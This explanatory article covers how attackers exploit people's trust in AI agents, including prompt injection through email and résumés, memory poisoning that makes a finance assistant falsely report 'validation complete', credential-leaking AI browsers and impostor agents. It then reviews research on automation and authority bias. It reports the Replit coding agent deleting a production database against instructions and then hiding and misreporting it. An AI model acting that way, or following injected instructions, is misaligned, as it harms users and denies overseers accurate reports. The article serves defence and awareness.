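# How AI agents exploit human trust: automation bias, authority and requests for credentials

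## What is human-agent trust exploitation, and how does it differ from ordinary phishing?

Human-agent trust exploitation means using a person's trust in an AI agent to obtain secrets from them, or to get them to take or approve a harmful action. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, says that her email account is at risk and gives a link for signing in again. The assistant repeats the warning and the link in its summary as its own advice. She signs in, and the linked page sends her password to the stranger.

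An agent here is an AI system that answers questions and also uses tools to take actions, such as reading mail, browsing or making payments. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security risks, describes agents in its guide to agentic threats as systems in which a language model plans the steps towards a goal, tracks and revises them, and decides what the program does next. In older mail software a programmer fixed those steps in advance, but when a language model chooses them, text that reaches the model can change what the program does.

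The stranger wanted a credential, which is anything that proves the right to access an account. Credentials include passwords, one-time codes, API keys (long strings with which one program identifies itself to another) and session cookies (small files that keep a browser logged in). The most important credential for agents is the access token, which most people never see. A service issues it after login, and software that holds it can act on the account without the password. Somebody can therefore lose control of an account without typing anything secret, for instance by clicking "allow" for the wrong application.

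The stranger combined social engineering, an old technique, with prompt injection, a newer one. Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over information or doing something harmful, rather than breaking the software. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarising a webpage that contains hidden instructions to disclose information or change its task. The attack works because the model treats the hidden text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. In the mail example, the stranger used prompt injection to alter the summary, then used the altered summary for the social engineering.

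### The OWASP definition

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), developed with more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners, is the usual reference for human-agent trust exploitation and lists it as item ASI09. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, says in the slide deck *Agentic Security* that attackers exploit users' excessive trust in an agent's output "through deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability", which leads to unsafe or fraudulent approvals. Fake explainability means that the agent explains an action with a plausible reason that hides the real one.

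In the slides' example for the entry, an attacker plants false information in the memory of a finance department's assistant. That information affects the assistant's check of a supplier payment, and the assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. The finance operator reads "validation complete" and approves the fraudulent payment.

In this example, a person, not the agent, moves the money using their own login, so the transaction is recorded under their name. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's restatement of the entry, calls the agent an "untraceable bad influence" on a human who performs the final, audited action, and concludes that the agent's part is invisible to forensics. SecureFlag, a training company, also notes that the logs show the user's approval, and it lists credential theft as a consequence. "Invisible" is probably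 too strong, since PointGuard AI itself recommends tamper-proof audit logs, which would be useless if there were nothing to log. An investigator who has the agent's messages and the contents of its memory can reconstruct what happened to the finance operator, but the payment system's records alone show only that an employee approved a bad invoice.

Sources disagree about how far the category extends. The short definition in the slides involves an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 487 publicly disclosed events under the OWASP headings, uses a looser working rule, in which a human relies too much on "deceptive or incorrect" output from an agent and takes the consequential action. By that rule, an accidental error qualifies if somebody acts on it. The psychology may well be the same with or without an attacker, since automation bias (the tendency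 to use an automated system's output in place of one's own checking) does not depend on why the output is wrong. But an error that nobody planted and nothing conceals is a reliability problem, and calling it exploitation uses the word too loosely.

The OWASP launch post and PointGuard AI give little evidence of how often human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) happens. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name a real incident or exploit for six of them. ASI09 is not one of the six. The post says only in general terms that polished explanations misled operators into approving harmful actions. PointGuard AI refers to "invoice copilot fraud" in production but gives no date or victim.

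The registry is better evidence, though on a slightly different question. In 36 of its 487 records, a person acted on an AI system's output, and in 31 of those 36 a real party suffered real harm. Where the agent itself acted, the share with real harm was 33%. Kumar and colleagues warn against inferences such as that bad advice is more dangerous than bad actions, because the registry collects what people chose to publish. Researchers publish many demonstrations in which an agent does something harmful in a test, whereas cases of people following bad advice probably become public mainly after the damage is done. The 36 records also include plain errors, so they can't be used as a count of deliberate deception.

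Credential theft clearly falls outside the definition when the attacker tricks only the software. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the "BioShocking" tests of June 2026, in which the security firm LayerX presented a task as a game to six AI browsers and plugins, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. All six copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker, though the user had read no false statement and approved nothing.

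### Who is at fault

When an agent does mislead its user, the blame can lie in four different places.

The attacker can be the agent's maker. A company or a criminal releases an assistant that is useful enough to keep, but builds it to collect secrets or push people towards particular choices. The agent then works as its designer intended. A hostile add-on can also turn an agent against its owner, even if its makers meant no harm. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers or in the cloud, has a marketplace for such add-ons, called "skills", which other users write. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. Because the finding counts weaknesses, it is only weak evidence of how many skills are malicious.

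An outsider can also hijack an honest agent, as in the mail example. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call this agent-mediated deception, in which the attacker compromises the agent and the agent then misleads its own user. They distinguish three assumptions that users make and an attacker can undermine: that the agent's information is authentic, its memory is accurate, and its tools do what they appear to do. A hidden note in a job applicant's résumé attacks the information. The agent reads the note and recommends the applicant, and a manager makes the hire believing that the recommendation rests on merit. The finance example in the OWASP slides is an attack on memory, and it can work long after the attacker has gone.

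Li and colleagues give another example, which fits the definition less clearly. A malicious email takes over a mail agent, which sends out private data and then deletes the evidence. The user approves nothing, much as in the BioShocking tests, but a normal-looking inbox misleads them.

An attacker can impersonate an agent without having access to it. People looking for a well-known assistant land on an imitation and trust it because of the name. In May 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a fake website for Anthropic's Claude that installed a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access, on Windows users' machines. Impostors can also target other agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a classification of threats to agents, describes attackers who impersonate a trusted agent to pass instructions or tasks to another one with forged authority. If the receiving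 agent then misleads its user, the attacker has hijacked that agent as well as impersonating another.

Finally, an agent may deceive without anybody asking it to. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Sotiropoulos cites Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent then "hid it and lied about it", giving misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. Whether or not "lied" is the right word for a language model's output, the user must decide what to do next on the basis of a false report. OWASP puts the Replit case under a separate heading, ASI10, for rogue agents, and hijacking under ASI01. Those headings describe what has gone wrong with the agent, while ASI09 describes what happens to the person, so a single incident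 can belong under more than one.

An agent built by a hostile maker, an impostor, and a genuine agent misled by instructions injected into an email can all look identical to the user, but preventing each kind of attack takes different measures. Choosing an assistant from a reputable company and checking that it is genuine helps against the first two. It doesn't help against the injected email, because the agent reading it is genuine.

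### How it differs from phishing

In ordinary phishing, a criminal poses as a bank, an employer or a delivery company and sends someone a message to try to get a password or payment from them. The message arrives uninvited, so most advice is to check the sender's address, distrust urgency and avoid the link.

Li and colleagues argue that agent-mediated deception differs from ordinary phishing in two ways. First, a person who gives an agent a task is acting as a manager waiting for a result, and in their phrase, the user's question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" Second, a phisher deceives the target directly, while here the attacker deceives the agent, which then passes the deception to the user and bypasses the defences the user keeps for outsiders.

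If the woman in the mail example had opened the stranger's email herself, she would have seen an unfamiliar address and perhaps clumsy wording or a spam warning. The assistant's summary left these out and restated the claim in its usual tone, among items that were true. The assistant had also been right about the delivery and about her sister, so she had fairly good reasons to trust it. If she also thinks the assistant is an expert on account security, authority bias (the tendency to comply with or believe a source because of its apparent rank, office or expertise) adds to her trust.

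This contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Li and colleagues write that users are naturally sceptical of unsolicited email, but phishing persists because not everyone is. Criminals also exploited trusted intermediaries before agents existed, by breaking into one employee's mailbox and writing to the others from it. With an agent that reads incoming mail, they don't need to break in. The agent's job includes reading strangers' messages, so anyone who can email the user has a chance of getting their own words into its summary.

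The contrast also fits some cases better than others. A fake Claude website is close to plain phishing, with an assistant's brand in place of a bank's. A hijack has both features that Li and colleagues describe. An agent that misreports its own work involves delegation but no outside attacker, and the user has no suspicious message to find. Even a hijack can end in ordinary phishing, as it did when the woman typed her password into a phishing page.

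### Why the matter has grown

Until recently, a chatbot that gave false advice could do little else, because it could not reach the user's accounts. Personal agents can, and they became mass-market products in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced its agent on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026), describing it as a secure and private agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that it can order groceries or call customer service for a user, and that some experts were worried about privacy. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's October report, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use is lower. Internal data from a few weeks after the launch, described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million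 Weekly Users*, showed more than 3 million people giving the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way.

On 29 September, OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on". At first only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use them. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats the wider release as a move in OpenAI's competition with Meta. OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves, had more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the time Wang and colleagues wrote their survey. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use.

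Account access is part of what these products offer. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. A password manager may help, since a user whose agent can already sign in has less reason to type a password when prompted for one. But it also gives a hijacked agent more access from the start.

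When an agent needs approval, the user takes the final step, as in the finance example. In one everyday use that OpenAI advertises, a Dot notices a price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A user who approves without reading the policy is relying on the agent's account of it.

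## Why do people accept automated advice without checking it?

A user can check the television refund by reading the shop's price-match policy. Checking every time would defeat the purpose of an assistant, so people check some things and accept the rest. Psychologists were studying how people choose what to check long before AI agents existed, first with flight simulators and pilots and later with doctors.

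### Automation bias, complacency and trust

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition of automation bias from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers. They define it as people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here something like "if the system raised no alarm, all is well".

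The rule of thumb can fail in two ways. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. For example, an accounts clerk pays a duplicate invoice because the software that checks for duplicates did not flag it. A commission error means following the system's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

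Automation complacency means reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It concerns a person's attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight they give the output in a particular decision. Researchers typically treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The clerk may well show both. She has stopped looking through the invoices because the software usually catches duplicates, and she takes the absence of a flag as proof that an invoice is fine.

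Accepting a system's advice without checking it is justified, rather than biased, when there is good reason to think the advice is at least as good as the answer a person would reach alone. In *Better Together* (2025), which reports two hiring experiments, finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. A recruiter would have had good reason to rely on those reports, even though doing so would sometimes have led to a wrong choice.

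Trust is an attitude that may not determine what people do. In interviews with trainee GPs in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most insisted that the doctor remained responsible for decisions, but three of them recalled a case in which they had risked being strongly influenced by a language model's output.

Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that words such as "over-reliance" can misdescribe why an error happened and lead organisations to the wrong remedy, usually training or a new procedure. If the clerk's software displays only the invoices it has flagged, telling her to be more careful will not help much.

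### The flight experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

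The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so an employer would probably be right to buy it. But the remaining errors cluster where the aid fails, which matters much more if someone else can choose when it fails.

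The students followed the aid even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, and they did so despite underestimating its reliability. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They were earning course credit and had no passengers to worry about, so the exact rates may not carry over to people at work.

### Wrong advice in medicine

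Doctors have more at stake, and researchers have tested them often. In a 2012 systematic review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction, Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong.

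*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a far larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment is good evidence of what trained people do when a system they trust is wrong. It doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in practice, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of images.

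The radiologists saw only a category, but a language model gives paragraphs of advice, with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and they were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the model's age hardly affects the result.

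The 14-point gap is an average over cases with good and bad advice, so the gap on the three corrupted cases was probably about twice as large. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap reflects help that the misled physicians did not get. The trial cannot separate this missing help from the harm done by bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then again after seeing the answer of CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical literature and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues argue that the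 doctors relied on CORA selectively, since people who simply deferred would almost never have kept their own answer. That seems a fair description of the average, but losing a correct answer in about a third of such conflicts is not a small risk.

Some trials have found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists went wrong with it in 12 of those 120 times, or 10%, which is the relevant rate when an attacker controls the advice.

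### Wrong advice from chatbots

Outside medicine, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants worked alone, while others could use a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot were 25 points more accurate than those working alone when its answers were correct, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong, so faulty advice was worse than no advice.

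Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 participants. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the difference only slightly. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an answer without constructing one.

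Sometimes checking the advice would have helped little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 hard questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly, so many of them lacked the knowledge to do better on their own.

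Evidence from office work is thinner. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI responses on five knowledge-work projects, three of which contained planted errors. Their judgements were generally less accurate on those three, but the difference reversed in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

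### Why people skip the check

People check automated advice less when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to corroborate independently. The finance operator in the OWASP example could approve with a click, but to check the advice, they would have had to look up the supplier and the company's payment policy.

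The time and effort people save by relying on automation may be partly imaginary. Across three experiments with 2,691 people, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that using a chatbot brought no gain in efficiency. People who had used one then misjudged even more how much time it saves, and used it more often. Skitka's students who had the aid found the task as difficult as those without it and reported as much effort.

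Parasuraman and Manzey found that competing tasks make people complacent, and the joystick task kept Skitka's students busy throughout. A short deadline seems to have a different effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below a threshold. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. Shaw and Nave's participants also did worse with a faulty chatbot whether or not they had to hurry. Giving people more time would therefore probably not be enough to stop them from accepting wrong advice.

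Past reliability also encourages people to stop looking. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct ratings before the first wrong one, although the experiment cannot show how much those ten contributed, because every radiologist saw them. Skitka's table of correlations fits the idea. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (The text of her report describes this as an effect of higher perceived reliability, which appears to be a slip, since the measure was the estimated failure rate.)

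People may also feel that the machine is now responsible for the job. Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66). That feeling may have caused the errors, or students who had stopped watching the gauges may have explained it that way afterwards. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of each pair had instructions to monitor the instruments, but pairs made about as many errors of each kind as individuals did. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Requiring two signatures on a payment may therefore protect a company less than it expects, particularly if both signatories read the same agent's summary.

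Finally, language models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The nearest evidence concerns reasons and citations. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians were sceptical of a model's conclusions when they could not see the evidence behind them. Chanda and colleagues show that apparent evidence can overcome that scepticism. Doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The gap is very large, though the numbers are small and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so those already wavering may have read them generously.

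Explanations can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with different kinds of AI support. When a language model explained its prediction, they agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of incorrect ones, the highest rates of any condition. Readers can find fault with a poor argument. But people still failed to recover from more than half of the incorrect predictions, and an attacker will write an explanation to survive inspection. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

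### Experience and accountability

Expertise gives some protection. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still fell by 37 points. In aviation, the relation can even reverse. Mosier and her co-workers found in one study that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. A 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan either. Expertise is also specific to a subject, so having read thousands of mammograms does not help a radiologist judge whether to sign in to her email again when her AI assistant asks her to.

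Holding people accountable seems to make them check automated advice only if they feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-style accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This finding came from a later analysis, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had not been present, so people asked afterwards whether they checked can give a sincere but wrong answer.

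Money and immediate feedback had a clearer effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned right away whether each answer was correct. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that rejection of faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, and a victim of fraud does not get immediate feedback. The finance operator may not learn that the invoice was false until the real supplier asks to be paid.

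### When is a check worth its cost?

Much unchecked advice is a sensible gamble. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice, and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error, it pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an assistant gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, a wrong payment loses $500, and a check takes $2 worth of the user's time. The check saves 1/1,000 × $500 = $0.50 on average, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth making. It would break even at an error rate of 2/500, or one in 250. If the check found only half of the errors, the break-even rate would be one in 125.

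The user can estimate the error rate from the assistant's record. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, after *n* correct results and no errors, the user can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 750 correct payments with no errors, the user can be fairly sure that the rate is below one in 250, and can reasonably stop checking.

This reasoning assumes that the next payment comes from the same process as the earlier ones. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing which requests are false. Suppose an assistant passes on 10,000 messages in a year, 15 of them ask the user to sign in to an account again, and an attacker planted five of those 15. If no other messages are false, one message in 2,000 is false overall. If each false message would cost the user $500, checking a message saves $0.25 on average. Among the sign-in requests, one in three is false,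 and a check saves about $167. A user who judges a sign-in request by the assistant's overall record underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 600.

The attacker can also choose the size and timing of the loss. An accidental error may fall on a $20 payment or a $20,000 one, but a thief will prefer the $20,000 payment. At that size, a $2 check is worth its cost even if only one request in 10,000 is false. The finance assistant's good record is genuine until someone plants false information in its memory. Its 750 correct payments are therefore evidence about accidental mistakes, but almost no evidence about a payment that somebody has tampered with.

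It therefore makes more sense to base the decision to check on what a request would give away than on how well the assistant has done so far. Information about the particular case seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which a general accuracy figure, together with a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, raised scores by 7.6 points. The check must also be able to find the error. Asking a hijacked assistant whether it is sure takes almost no effort but is almost useless. An out-of-band check, which is confirmation through a separate channel that the requester does not control, takes more effort but can reveal the fraud.

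### When people reject the machine instead

People also ignore good automated advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper, which found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it forecasts better than a human. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In one of the trials in *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone, which suggests that the physicians ignored some good advice.

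Doctors in a working clinic may be less likely than those in experiments to accept automated advice unchecked. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's text. The comparison tested only for copying, so it does not show how the doctors would have responded to planted errors.

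In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when people weighed the algorithm's advice against their own judgement, and among experienced forecasters.

These results conflict less than their names suggest. Algorithm aversion appears mainly when people have watched the algorithm fail or have expertise of their own, while algorithm appreciation appears when lay people receive advice on an unfamiliar question and have seen no failures. Dietvorst and his co-authors found in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An agent that shows a draft and invites edits may overcome aversion in the same way, even if the draft is misleading.

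A user who has caught an assistant in several mistakes is probably harder to deceive through it. When an outsider hijacks a good assistant, its user has seen few mistakes and is often asking about something they do not understand well.

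## When do people treat a machine as an authority?

People sometimes follow instructions from a source they have never dealt with before. Suppose a new employee gets a message from the company's "IT security assistant" on her first morning. She has never seen it be right or wrong, so if she complies, she is probably relying on its name.

### Rank and reliability

Authority bias means deferring to apparent rank, office or expertise, whereas automation bias means relying on a system instead of checking. Either can lead an employee to comply with the same request, but an experimenter can in principle separate them. If fewer employees comply when the same message comes from "Helper" instead of "IT security assistant", authority explains some of the compliance. If fewer comply after the assistant has made several mistakes under the same name, employees had been relying on its record.

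People accept a calculator's answers because calculators are almost always right and long division is slow, not because a calculator has any rank. A satnav is a slightly harder case because it phrases its output as orders, but a driver who ignores "turn left" breaks no rule and disobeys nobody. Following a satnav down a closed road is therefore a commission error and has little to do with authority.

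Employees may comply with the IT security assistant both because they have found it reliable and because it appears to speak for a department whose instructions they are supposed to follow. With a chatbot that speaks for a bank, the bank's authority can be enough on its own. A customer may think the chatbot is rather stupid and still give it her account number because she believes the bank is entitled to ask.

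Deferring to an authority is often sensible, as is relying on a machine. A bank, for example, knows more about a customer's account than the customer does. But authority, unlike reliability, covers only certain requests. A real IT department can tell an employee to install an update, but it doesn't need her password, because it can reset the password itself. She therefore has to check both whether the message really comes from IT and whether IT has a legitimate reason to ask.

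### How far people obey other people

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, described the best-known experiment on obedience in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Forty men from the New Haven area came to what they thought was a study of memory. The experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 volts each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four fixed prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

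Twenty-six of the 40 men went to the maximum of 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go that far.

A high-school biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter. He had no power over the participants, who could keep their $4.50 whatever they did. His authority came from the coat, the laboratory and the university's name, all of which other people had supplied.

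The famous 65% obedience rate comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Eight factors affected the rate, including how legitimate and directive the experimenter was and how far he was from the participant. When participants sat in the same room as the learner, the rate was 40%, according to Scientific American.

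Critics have attacked both the ethics and the interpretation of Milgram's experiments. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) points to the distress that participants reported and argues that Milgram's deception made matters worse. It also questions his repeated claim that he debriefed everyone. Obedience may also involve more than submission to rank. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, researchers asked people why they had followed orders to give shocks, and 31 of 70 answers mentioned helping the science. People may also obey an instruction because they support its stated purpose, and nearly everyone supports a purpose such as "to keep your account safe".

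Ethical limits make a full repeat of Milgram's experiment almost impossible. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped his 70 participants at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protested aloud in the version he copied. In Milgram's original, 79% of those who passed that point went on to the end, at 450 volts. Burger found only slightly less obedience than Milgram had. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 people reached 150 volts in the condition closest to Milgram's. These results are decent evidence that people have not become much less obedient in a laboratory, although any claim about what they would do at 450 volts is an extrapolation.

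Hofling's 1966 hospital study is closer to the situation of somebody reading an agent's message, because the authority was only a voice on the telephone. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug, Astroten. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephoned order. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the 22 went to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one asked who he was and why he was on the ward.

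Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, and only they clearly showed authority bias. The first group had failed to check, much as Skitka's students did when their monitoring aid stayed silent. So even the standard example of workplace obedience involves both authority bias and a failure to check.

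Rank and Jacobson did not get the same result when they tried something similar in 1977. Only 2 of their 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. But their caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. All three changed at once, so nobody can say which mattered. Simply Psychology considers a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues the most trustworthy evidence on the question. In it, an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 emergency teams a wrong drug order, and 24 followed it.

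Someone at home whose AI assistant tells them their login has expired is probably more like Hofling's nurses than Rank and Jacobson's. This person doesn't know the subject well, can't easily tell who is behind the request and has no colleague to ask. They may also overestimate how likely they are to refuse. Of 33 nurses and student nurses who only read Hofling's scenario, 31 said they would refuse. These were not the nurses who received the phone call, and most were students, so the size of the gap between predicted and actual refusals is uncertain.

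### Robots that give orders

Researchers at the University of Manitoba adapted Milgram's method to a machine, replacing the shocks with a tedious task. Whenever a participant tried to quit, an experimenter insisted that they continue, using prods such as "We haven't collected enough data yet." For half the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the rest, it was a 58 cm robot with a child-like voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence (World Economic Forum, *Can robots be managers, too?*, 2014). Vice's *A robot made me do it* reports that 46% obeyed the robot to the end, compared with 86% for the man. The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot.

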